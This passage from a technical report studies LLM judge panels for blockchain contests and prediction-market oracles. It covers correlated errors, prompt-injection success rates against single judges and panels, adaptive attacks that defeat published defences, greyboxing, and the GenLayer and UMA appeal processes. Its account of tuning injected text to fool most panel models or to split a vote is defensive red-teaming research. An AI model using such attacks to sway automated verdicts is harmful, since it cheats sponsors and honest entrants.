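Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the majority label counted as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. Five judges were worth 1.96, and adding more judges like these could not raise the total above about 2.6.

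The panel agreed with the human majority on 72.0 percent of items, while the best single judge reached 71.8 percent. Kohli's simulation predicted about 94 percent for independent judges with the same individual error patterns. On two similar sets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. To use the best member instead, a developer would need cases with known answers to identify it. More elaborate ways of combining votes hardly helped, and the best stable method closed 11 percent of the gap on one dataset.

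Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it may seem. All nine judges chose the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1 percent of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02 percent would have been wrong.

Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Errors had an average correlation of 0.44 within a company and 0.39 across companies. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. The effective number fell to 1.93 when Kohli kept only the best model from each company, and to 1.94 when the judges were asked to reason before answering.

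Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three datasets, so people share errors too, but less than the models do.

A much larger panel gave a similar result. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same collections and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. But the effective number depends on the purpose. When the aim was to reproduce how people's opinions split, rather than to match one right answer, the 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 3.75 independent human labels.

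### Panels that settle prediction markets

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested a panel on a task closer to GenLayer's. In blockchain terms, an oracle is the mechanism that supplies a contract with information about events in the outside world. Three models settled 1,189 questions with known outcomes from the market platform Kalshi. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and an OpenAI model identified as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text but as GPT-4o in its results tables. All three read the same search results, as validators would read the same page.

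| Method | Questions settled correctly |
|---|---|
| Each model alone | 81.2% to 82.4% |
| Majority of three | 82.9% |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 83.4% |
| Majority, if errors were independent | About 91% |
| Debate, then majority | 76.1% |

The majority vote was right on only about six more questions than the best single model. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so by the same formula the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77 percent of the time.

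One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, and the correct answer was yes. All three models found the figures but answered no because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law. More models with the same cautious tendency would have given the same answer, and a trader who had noticed the tendency could have bet on it without planting any text.

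In the debate, each of the three models answered, read the anonymous reasoning of the other two and could then change its answer. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. The majority vote got about 80 more questions right than the debate did, so most of the gap must have existed before the models read each other's reasoning. Kota attributes the debate's poor result to confident models that led others to drop correct answers, but these counts don't support that as the main cause. The cause remains unclear, because the paper describes the first round as identical to independent voting.

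The study is therefore weak evidence that debate does harm, but it offers no reason to add the extra round. In a judging system, debate also creates a new route for injected text. If one model follows an instruction hidden in a page and repeats it in its reasoning, the instruction enters the other models' prompts even if those models were not given the page.

### What mixed panels do against an attack

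Kohli and Kota measured honest errors, while *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested panels against injected text. It used five judge models, all well behind those of late 2026, on four tasks with 50 prompts each. An attack counted as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or reversed a comparison between two answers. The table gives success rates for a plain instruction and for an automated search that kept revising the attack text in response to the judge's output.

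| Judge or panel | Plain instruction | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 42.9% |
| Three models, same architecture | 38.5% | 47.6% |
| Three models, mixed | 29.3% | 39.4% |
| Five models, mixed | 18.7% | 26.8% |
| Seven models, mixed | 12.4% | 19.3% |

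Maloyan's thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, presents the fall in attack success rate from 73.8 to 19.3 percent as the main result for panels, but the first figure is for the weakest single judge. Compared with Claude 3 Opus alone, seven mixed models lowered the rate from 42.9 to 19.3 percent, and three mixed models hardly lowered it. The thesis gives wider margins of error than the earlier paper (5.5 points instead of 2.5 for the panel of seven), but the drop from 42.9 percent is still too large to be chance.

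The voting rule may explain part of it. The panels needed at least 60 percent agreement for a decision, so a panel of seven needed five votes, one more than a simple majority.

The jury theorem can't explain the improvement, as the thesis acknowledges. Under the automated search, Gemma-3-4B resists only 26 percent of the time, far below the one half the theorem requires. The thesis suggests instead that an attack tuned to one model only sometimes works on others. The 2025 paper measured this by taking attacks that had succeeded on one model and trying them on others. Between open models, 51 to 63 percent carried over, depending on the type of attack. The rate was 22 to 35 percent from open models to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and 21 to 32 percent between those two.

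A rough calculation shows that this explanation is plausible. Suppose an attack fools its target model 74 percent of the time, and each success carries over to each of six other models independently with probability 0.3. To win a majority of the seven, the attack must also fool at least three of the other six, which happens in 26 percent of those cases. It then fools the panel about 19 percent of the time, ignoring the rare cases in which it fools four or more of the others but not the target. With a probability of 0.6, as between the open models, it would fool the panel 61 percent of the time. The first result is close to the measured 19.3 percent, but the assumptions are so simple that the match may be a coincidence.

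A panel of different models can help against an attack even though the models' errors are highly correlated when there is no attack. Those errors tend to come from the case itself, such as an ambiguous sentence or a missing source, and all the models judge the same case. An attack tuned to one model exploits that model's peculiarities, which differ between models. The panel loses this advantage when the manipulation doesn't depend on such peculiarities. For example, a false statement on the page may mislead every model that can't check it. Altered guidelines also worked across models in the study by Ding and colleagues.

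The advantage also shrinks if the attacker knows which models the validators run, because they can tune a text against all of those models and submit it only once it fools most of them. Guessing the models isn't difficult on a network where many operators choose the same few popular ones.

The 2025 paper also compared attacks through submitted content with attacks on the judge's instructions. Attacks using plain instructions succeeded 42.3 percent of the time in submitted content and 58.7 percent in the judge's instructions. Attacks using automated search succeeded 53.2 and 68.5 percent of the time, respectively. A panel gives little protection against tampering with the judge's instructions, since all its models normally share them.

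Some attackers don't need to win over a majority of the models, because making them disagree is enough. The paper drew on a public Kaggle competition in which contestants wrote short essays designed to make judge models disagree as much as possible. On GenLayer, persistent disagreement leads to an undetermined result, which suits a sponsor who would rather not pay or a trader who is about to lose a bet.

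### Greyboxing

To counter attacks that work on many models, GenLayer deliberately makes its nodes differ from one another, which it calls greyboxing. Its *Greyboxing Documentation* lists three methods. A node can use different language models, possibly chosen according to the request, randomise settings such as the temperature, or modify the prompt. Each operator is responsible for its own greyboxing, because attackers could study a version that came with the software. GenLayer does supply some filters, which normalise characters and spaces in text, and sharpen images, add noise to them or recompress them.

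*The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* claims that a guaranteed universal attack becomes impossible to prepare when a random seed for each transaction determines the settings and the structure of the prompt, because a text that defeats one configuration will fail against another. Neither the post nor the documentation reports a test of the whole scheme, and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

**Varying the models** has the best support, because the panels of five and seven mixed models did much better than any single judge. It's less certain that the variety itself was responsible. Three mixed models let through 39.4 percent of the automated attacks, while three models of the same architecture let through 47.6 percent. With about 200 cases per figure, that gap could be chance.

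**Varying the settings** has little support. When Kohli raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5 for all nine judges, the effective number of votes went from 2.18 to 2.17. The experiment didn't test giving each judge a different setting.

**Varying the prompts** has mixed support. Rewording the request left the effective number at 2.17, and reversing the order of the labels left it at 2.15, again with the same change for every judge. Wording can matter much more against attacks, as Li, Xu and colleagues found when they changed the template. This supports the idea that an attack can fail when the prompt changes, but it also means that a node that picks its template at random may pick a weak one. The post also proposes giving validators roles, such as a sceptical lawyer or a financial auditor. Kohli says role prompts could change the correlation but didn't test them.

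The post's claim is also narrower than it sounds, because an attacker doesn't need guaranteed success. If a text works on 60 percent of all configurations and five nodes choose theirs at random, it fools a majority 68 percent of the time. Random variation can stop an attack from working every time, but the panel is safe only if the attack's success rate across configurations is well below one half. An attacker can aim for a high rate by testing texts on many models and prompts and keeping those that work on most of them.

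Greyboxing can also hurt honest entrants. Different prompts and models produce different scores for the same entry, so close cases will fail to reach agreement more often. Noise and recompression could lower a sharp photograph's score or destroy traces needed to check its authenticity. An operator who is allowed to rewrite the prompt may also change the meaning of the guidelines, by accident or on purpose. Operators have good reason to keep their changes secret from attackers, but an auditor can't reconstruct a vote without the prompt. Each node could publish a hash of its full prompt with its vote and reveal the prompt only if someone disputes the result.

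Letting the validators read different text would address the shared exposure more directly. For example, if two of five validators scored the work without the entrant's description, an instruction in the description could reach only the other three. It would have to fool all three to win a majority, unless one of the remaining two also erred. If the chance of fooling each validator is 0.6, all three are fooled 22 percent of the time, whereas an instruction that reaches all five wins a majority 68 percent of the time. Nobody has tested this arrangement, and it would not protect against instructions in the work itself.

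### Choosing the members and the voting rule

A developer who controls the panel can choose models whose errors overlap little. A less accurate model that makes unusual mistakes can improve a panel more than a stronger one that repeats the other members' mistakes. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced at most two with less redundant ones. The new panels scored 25 to 56 percent higher on a measure of diversity and were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, even though the models removed had ranked in the top six and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

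The method needs cases with known answers, and in Kohli's data the effective number settled after about 200 of them. None of these cases had been manipulated, but a model that differs usefully from the others on honest entries may still be easy to manipulate. The developer should also calculate the correlation on manipulated entries before choosing the panel.

A panel can also require more than a majority. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, had panels of up to six open models review database queries written by language models, and accepted a query only if every member judged it correct. Small panels of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries and still passed many good ones, though the result depended heavily on which models were on the panel. The study concerned unintentional errors in code, and the researchers could check whether the code was correct by running it.

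If errors were independent, a text that fools each of five models with probability 0.3 would fool all five only 0.2 percent of the time. But in the earlier example, where one manipulated entry in five contains strong text, requiring unanimity lowers the risk only from 21 to 15 percent, because that text usually fools all the models.

Requiring unanimity also makes it harder for good entries to win. If each of five judges independently recognises a deserving entry 90 percent of the time, a majority accepts it in 99 percent of cases, but all five do so in only 59 percent. A rival who posts a comment to make an entry fail needs to fool only one of the five judges, which works 83 percent of the time if each judge is independently fooled with a probability of 0.3.

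## Testing the system and reading the results

Even with a mixed panel, saved pages and locked guidelines, the sponsor doesn't know how often the contest would pay an undeserving entry. To find out, the developer has to run real entries, with and without manipulated text, through a private copy of the whole system that can't pay anyone.

### Building the test

The test needs entries whose right outcome is clear, such as entries from earlier rounds that several people have scored independently. People often disagree. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement of only 63 and 66 percent in two widely used collections of human comparisons. For the contest, the raters only have to agree on whether an entry deserves a 7. The test should include weak entries to detect undeserved prizes and strong entries to detect undeserved refusals.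 Entries that divide the raters belong in a separate set. They have no known right verdict, but the developer should still measure how often their outcome changes, because a small influence can change it.

The developer pairs each entry with a copy that differs only in the added attack text. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a test set for agents, similarly pairs each attacked task with a control that keeps the legitimate content and omits the attack. In the contest, the attack text goes into the description to test the direct channel and into the linked page to test the indirect channel. To test the criteria channel, the developer changes the guidelines and keeps the entries the same. The developer can take the attack text from published test sets. A third version of each entry, with harmless text of the same length, shows whether length alone changes the score. For strong entries, the attack text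 should try to lower the score.

Every version should go through the complete system several times, including text extraction, filters, output checks, voting and the payment rule. Testing the model alone doesn't show whether a later check would stop an injection or a retry would give it another chance. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

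For each run, the developer records the score, whether the system paid, refused or left the entry undecided, and which check intervened. The developer should also run clean entries with the defences on and off, since a defence can do more harm than the attacks it stops. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of its ordinary tasks, but only 39 percent with either the Protect AI or the PIGuard detector.

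Ordinary code can count the contest's wrong payments, but many other security tests need a model to decide whether an attack succeeded. That model's errors can distort comparisons between systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50 percent. The grading model is right 80 percent of the time on both, but it makes different kinds of error on each, so the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent.

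### Why an average can mislead

A hidden sentence might raise the scores of 100 weak entries by an average of 0.2 points. That average could come from 20 entries moving from 4 to 5, which changes no outcome, or from five entries moving from 4 to 8, which wins each of them a prize.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, measured both kinds of change. Twelve models reviewed 898 conference papers with and without a hidden request for a positive review. Among papers that a model had rated below 8 out of 10, the researchers counted how many scores rose and how many reached 8, which they treated as the acceptance threshold.

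| Model and conference | Scores that rose | Scores that reached 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, NeurIPS 2022 | 22.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, NeurIPS 2022 | 20.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, ICLR 2025 | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, NeurIPS 2022 | 74.2% | 65.4% |

GPT-5.4-mini raised more scores than GPT-4.1-mini, but none of the scores it raised reached 8. The ICLR scale may explain part of the difference, because it has no 7 and a paper that rises from 6 goes straight to 8. The contest's report should therefore include the number of entries that crossed the payment threshold, with the average shift as additional information.

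### How much a count can prove

Small tests give imprecise success rates. In the same study, Llama-3.3-70B rated only eight of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, so the success rate of 37.5 percent represents three papers. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 9 to 76 percent. An interval calculated this way contains the true rate in at least 95 percent of tests.

A test without a single success also leaves some risk. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result still allows:

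$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of 100 trials succeeds, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit on the success rate is 2.95 percent. The upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval is 3.6 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer as the one-sided limit, so showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a success.

The usual 95% confidence interval, which Miller recommends for evaluations with many questions, is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If no attacks succeed, the standard error is zero and the interval implies no risk. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this method for fewer than a few hundred cases. Exact binomial intervals, which most statistics programs can calculate, avoid the problem.

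### Repeated attempts

An attack that succeeds 16 percent of the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts with probability

$$1-(1-0.16)^5\approx 58\%$$

A success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded 89 percent of the time and another 31 percent. The first method was credited with a success if the best of its 392 outputs was harmful, while the second was allowed only one output.

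The formula is exact for one entry whose chance of success stays the same, but it overstates the risk when applied to an average over different cases. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the American standards institute NIST describes repeating five attacks 25 times each on an agent that ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57 percent for one attempt to 80 percent for 25, whereas the formula would predict almost 100. Some of the attacks evidently had very little chance of success however often the testers tried them. The developer should therefore measure the effect of repetition directly.

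In the contest, an attempt can be a second entry, a corrected resubmission, an automatic retry after a failed check, a new leader or an appeal. Each gives an injection another chance if the system stops at the first acceptable result. To keep the risk over five attempts below 5 percent, the injection's success rate per attempt must be no more than about 1 percent. The rules should therefore cap resubmissions, and the program should retry only after technical faults, up to a fixed limit.

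### More runs or more cases

Running one entry 300 times says a great deal about that entry and hardly anything about the next one. Miller splits the variance of a measured average into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases, $K$ the number of runs of each, $x$ a case's long-run average and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance between runs of case $i$. More runs reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, where the cases' averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per case cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but adding runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of cases always halves the variance.

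The cases also have to differ from one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used school mathematics problems generated by a program from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score between samples was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants from each of ten templates. Results on variants of one template correlated at about 0.74, so by the formula for the effective number of votes, ten variants carry as much information as 1.3 independent problems. A test that plants the same sentence in 100 entries has a similar weakness, so the developer should vary the attack texts as well as the entries.

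How much this matters depends on what the test is meant to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. Enough runs can determine the first almost exactly, but the sponsor needs the second because it wants to know about next year's entries.

### Static and adaptive tests

These calculations assume that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. A static test, which uses a fixed list of known attacks, can't check this assumption, so the developer also needs an adaptive test.

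*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, shows how far the two can differ. Its 12 defences fall into four groups:

- **Prompting:** Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO, which adds an optimised safety text to the prompt
- **Training:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign
- **Detectors:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor
- **Information hidden from the attacker:** DataSentinel and MELON

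Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero for their defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. RPO and Circuit Breakers, which guard against requests for harmful content rather than prompt injection, failed in at least 96 percent of cases.

The results for agents running on GPT-5 Mini show what a static test can miss. The adaptive search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

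| Defence added to GPT-5 Mini | Success of a published attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 | 75% |
| Protect AI | 0% | 81% | 81 | 42% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 | 54% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 45 | 77% |
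| Model Armor | 0% | 56% | 76 | 61% |
| MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 | 66% |

The adaptive tests used 80 scenarios. If an attack failed in 80 independent trials, the upper confidence limit on its success rate would be 3.7 percent. That limit accounts for sampling error in tests of that attack, but not for attacks that nobody tried. In NIST's tests of the Claude agent, for example, new attacks developed on some tasks and tested on others succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the most effective attack already known.

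Some designs resist these attacks. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads outside text, because the attacks would fail by design in most of the scenarios. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tried more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups that guarded secrets. Only a filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before delivery, prevented every leak, in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can search an answer for a known secret, but it can't tell whether a score is false.

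The argument against relying on adaptive tests is that they assume more effort and access than many real attackers have. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge assuming large computing resources, because they wanted to know whether a defence can fail, not how hard it is to break. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) limits the number of queries in its tests because real attackers pay for them and risk detection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87 percent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but 66 percent at the full budget. In one scenario of Nasr and colleagues' human competition, at most 0.3 percent of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching. An entrant with one attempt and no feedback has a success rate closer to that figure than to the 69 percent in the table.

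However, if the entrant can practise on a copy of the system, 800 queries at five cents each would cost $40, far less than a $1,000 prize. The developer should run a static test first, since a system that fails it needs no further testing, and then an adaptive test with a budget that matches the prize. The adaptive test should include people, because the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of 29 scenarios, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

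Attacks found in one test can also be reused in another. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A contest that runs on a cheap model should therefore include attacks that worked on a more robust one.

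### Which benchmarks measure verdicts

Most public benchmarks for prompt injection measure what an agent does, such as sending a file. In *LivePI* (2026), GPT-5.3 reads a record of the agent's actions and decides whether the attack achieved its goal. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors in isolation, against attackers who don't adapt. Few benchmarks measure whether an injection changes a verdict, and two for judge models contain no attacks. SAGE, from Feng and colleagues, checks whether a judge's preferences are consistent, and *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tests sensitivity to prompt wording.

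| Benchmark | What it measures | Use for the contest |
|---|---|---|
| RobustJudge | Verdicts under 15 attacks | Choosing a model and template, attack texts |
| *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* | Verdicts on papers with hidden text | Model for testing linked pages |
| SAGE | Consistency of verdicts, no attacks | Choosing a stable judge |
| *JudgeSense* | Effect of prompt wording, no attacks | Checking the template |
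| AgentDojo, *AgentSecBench*, *LivePI* | Agents' actions | Only if the judge has tools |
| *PIDS-Bench* | Detectors | Choosing a filter |

None of these benchmarks includes the contest's panel, payment threshold or guidelines, so they can't replace a test of the contest itself.

### A worked test report

**All figures in this example are invented.** The contest uses five validators with different models, a detector, saved pages and a check that compares decisions at the threshold of 7. Before testing, the sponsor decided to allow automatic payment only if the upper end of the 95 percent interval was below 5 percent for the rate at which weak entries are paid and below 10 percent for the rate at which strong entries are refused.

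The developer tested 300 weak and 100 strong entries. In the direct and indirect tests, every entry carried a different attack text. The developer ran each version five times but took the counts from the first run, because a live entry gets only one verdict.

| Test | Average score shift | Wrong decisions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak entries, clean | None | 3 of 300 paid | 1.0% | 0.2–2.9% |
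| Weak, direct channel | +0.2 | 6 of 300 paid | 2.0% | 0.7–4.3% |
| Weak, indirect channel | +0.5 | 27 of 300 paid | 9.0% | 6.0–12.8% |
| Weak, criteria channel | +0.6 | 42 of 300 paid | 14.0% | 4–24% |
| Weak, indirect channel, adaptive | Not recorded | 14 of 40 paid | 35.0% | 21–52% |
| Strong, clean, defences off | None | 2 of 100 refused | 2.0% | 0.2–7.0% |
| Strong, clean, defences on | None | 4 of 100 refused | 4.0% | 1.1–9.9% |
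| Strong, hostile comment on page | −0.4 | 8 of 100 refused | 8.0% | 3.5–15.2% |

The direct channel passed the test. Five entries won only with the added text, and two won only without it. If the text made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 45 percent of the time, so the test found no clear effect.

**The indirect channel failed**, because even the lower end of the interval is above 5 percent. Over five runs, 51 of the 300 entries (17 percent) won at least once. That is less than the 38 percent expected if the attempts were independent, but almost twice the rate for one run. In the adaptive test, an outside tester who knew the defences had 150 queries for each of 40 other entries and got 14 of those entries paid. Hostile comments also failed the second condition, although with 100 entries their effect could be chance.

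**The criteria channel failed the test.** The developer wrote ten slanted versions of the guidelines and judged 30 entries with each. Each version led to between 0 and 12 wrong payments. The interval treats each version as one case, because treating all 300 verdicts as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow range of 10 to 18 percent. The hash check blocked every edit after publication, so the risk is that somebody slants the guidelines before then.

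**Clean entries: passed, narrowly.** The defences may have cost two strong entries their prize, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

The contest will not launch with automatic payment. It can open if a person checks every winning entry before payment and someone with no stake in the contest approves the guidelines. Meanwhile, the developer will remove comments from the saved pages, compare all extracted text with the rendered page and limit each entrant to one submission. The indirect test will then run again on 300 new weak entries, because the developer will have adjusted the system to the old ones. The system passes if it pays no more than seven of them, the highest count that keeps the whole interval below 5 percent. Even if the system passes, a person will check any prize large enough to make a search like the outside tester's worthwhile.

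## Escalating doubtful cases and correcting wrong verdicts

Escalation means passing a case from automatic decision to a larger panel or to people. A person can check every winner of a small contest, but a platform that settles thousands of cases a day has to choose which ones people see. Escalation helps only if the system picks the right cases and the second judges have better evidence than the first.

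### Signals for review

Kota looked for a routing rule in the results of the three-model panel that settled 1,189 Kalshi questions. The table sorts the questions by whether the models agreed and whether their average stated confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three models agreed | 563 questions, 97.87% right | 415 questions, 75.42% right |
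| Two against one | 46 questions, 56.52% right | 165 questions, 58.18% right |

Kota proposes settling only the unanimous, high-confidence questions automatically. These made up 47 percent of the set, and the panel got all but 12 of them right. When the models disagreed, the majority was right only slightly more than half the time, however confident the models were. Accepting every unanimous answer would cover 82 percent of the questions but let through 114 wrong answers, more than half of the panel's 203 errors.

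The cut-off of 0.91 comes from the same questions, so the rule may do worse on new ones. A more serious limit is that nobody was trying to cause these errors. Kota did not test planted evidence, but suggests that a false source that misled only two of the three models would split the vote and so send the case to a person. A source that misled all three would produce a unanimous answer. The answer would probably also be confident, because the models would have a page that seemed to settle the question. Strong attack text could therefore keep a case from being reviewed.

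Kota also proposes letting models abstain when they have too little evidence, which would send more cases to people. This helps when a search has missed the decisive article, but an attacker can keep a model from abstaining by planting a page that appears to supply the missing evidence.

The contest therefore needs some signals that don't come from the judge model.

| Signal | Source | What it finds | What gets past it |
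|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Validators' votes | Close calls, weak attack text | Text that fools most models |
| Low confidence | Judge model | Missing or conflicting evidence | Text that makes the model confident |
| Hidden text | Comparison of the page with the extracted text | White or covered text | Visible false statements |
| Unusual score | Comparison with scores for similar entries | Large jumps | A modest 7 |
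| Large sum at stake | The contract | Expensive mistakes | Many small prizes |

The size of the prize is the hardest signal to manipulate, since nothing in an entry can change it. An unusual score needs more care and should lead to a review rather than a refusal, because an outstanding entry can also receive one.

Review also takes time. If the contest escalated the same share of cases as Kota's rule does, people would have to read about 211 of 400 entries. At ten minutes each, that would take about 35 hours.

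### Random audits

Some manipulated entries will trigger none of these signals, and only a random check can find them. Suppose 4 of the 400 entries won a prize this way. If the organiser audits 5 percent of all entries, or 20, they will find 0.2 manipulated entries on average. The chance of finding at least one is 19 percent, assuming the auditor recognises it. If the audit finds none, the manipulation rate could still be as high as 14 percent, by the formula for tests without a success.

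The same 20 audits are far more likely to find a manipulated entry if the organiser audits only winners. If 40 entries won, including all four manipulated ones, auditing 20 of them has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one manipulated entry. The organiser should still audit a few refused entries, because a rival's comment on the page may have caused a refusal.

A small audit is also a weak deterrent. If the prize were $1,000 and cheating always worked unless detected, a 5 percent chance of detection would make cheating unprofitable only if the penalty exceeded $19,000, which few contests could collect. The cases to audit should be drawn after the verdicts but before payment, in a way nobody can predict.

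### Appeals at GenLayer

Appeals rely on people outside the system to notice a wrong verdict. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, an appeal works as follows:

1. The validators accept a result, and a period called the finality window begins.
2. Someone who disagrees requests an appeal and posts a bond.
3. New validators review the result and decide whether to reopen the case.
4. If they reopen it, a new leader repeats the task, and the old and new validators vote on the outcome together.
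5. Further appeals roughly double the number of validators until a majority agrees or all validators have taken part.

In *Basic Concepts of GenLayer Fee Distribution*, written for a simulator of the network's fees, five validators vote first, seven new ones hear the appeal, and a combined group of 11 votes on the new result. The largest group in *GenLayer Fee Distribution Simulator* has 1,000 validators.

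A successful appellant gets back 1.5 times the bond, and an unsuccessful one loses all of it. A bystander therefore profits on average only if the appeal has more than a two-in-three chance of succeeding. The sponsor and the other entrants have a stronger motive to appeal if overturning the verdict would save or win them a prize. According to the simulator's document, only leaders and validators can appeal, but according to GenLayer's main documentation, anyone can. An appeal can also fail because there isn't enough money to pay the validators. GenLayer lets the contract's developer set a minimum fee to cover this, and the developer should set one.

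GenLayer's *Finality* doesn't give the length of the appeal window, which is longer for contracts that use language models or web data. The contest's rules should state the length in hours, because an entrant who learns of a refusal after the window closes can't appeal.

GenLayer claims that the larger groups make manipulated input less likely to succeed. As with any panel, that holds only if the input fools each validator less than half the time. If a hidden sentence fools each of the seven new validators independently with probability 0.3, a majority votes to overturn the false score 87 percent of the time. If the probability is 0.6, that falls to 29 percent, and an honest appellant loses more than half the bond on average.

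The documented steps don't include cleaning the material or submitting evidence, so the appellant has no set way to point out the hidden sentence. If the contract fetches the page again, the new validators may receive the same injection, or the entrant may have removed it by then. If it uses a saved copy, they will receive the same text. A developer can improve on this by having the contract accept a cleaned copy for appeals, prepared by someone with no stake in the result.

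### Disputes at UMA

Polymarket, a large prediction market, settles its questions through UMA, a service whose final judges are people. Polymarket's *Resolution* sets out the steps:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone can dispute it within two hours by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market pays out.
3. A first dispute leads to a second proposal, which is open to challenge as well.
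4. If someone disputes that too, people have 24 to 48 hours to submit evidence in UMA's chat channels.
5. Holders of UMA's token then vote for about 48 hours.

The winning side gets its bond back plus half of the loser's, so a bystander again needs a better than two-in-three chance of winning to expect a profit. Traders who would lose money from a false result have a much stronger motive to dispute it, but in a small market they may not be watching during those two hours. UMA's *What is a prediction market dispute* reports that 1.67 percent of more than 22,000 proposals were disputed. The low rate may mean that most proposals were right, or that few people checked them.

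Barron's (2026) examined 50 randomly chosen UMA votes and found that 36 included voters with active bets on the market they were judging, although UMA describes its voters as people "without a direct stake in the outcome". All of these voters sided with their own bets. This doesn't prove they were dishonest, since people bet on what they believe, but they were not neutral.

The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found a voter with a stake in the outcome in only about one dispute in five. The gap between the two counts may come from different samples or ways of matching accounts. The Journal also found that in most disputed markets, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes. Vigna (2026) reports in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that a lawsuit alleges Polymarket's process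 is open to manipulation. Polymarket told Barron's that voters must deposit tokens and lose some for incorrect votes. But the vote determines which answer counts as correct, so the penalty doesn't deter a majority that votes for its own bets.

| | GenLayer | UMA, as Polymarket uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest motive to challenge | Sponsor and entrants with a prize at stake | Traders about to lose money |
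| Time to challenge | Finality window, no length given | Two hours per proposal |
| Cost of a failed challenge | The whole bond | The whole bond, typically $750 |
| Final judges | Up to 1,000 validators running models | Token holders |
| Material | The same task and sources | The market's rules and any evidence people submit |

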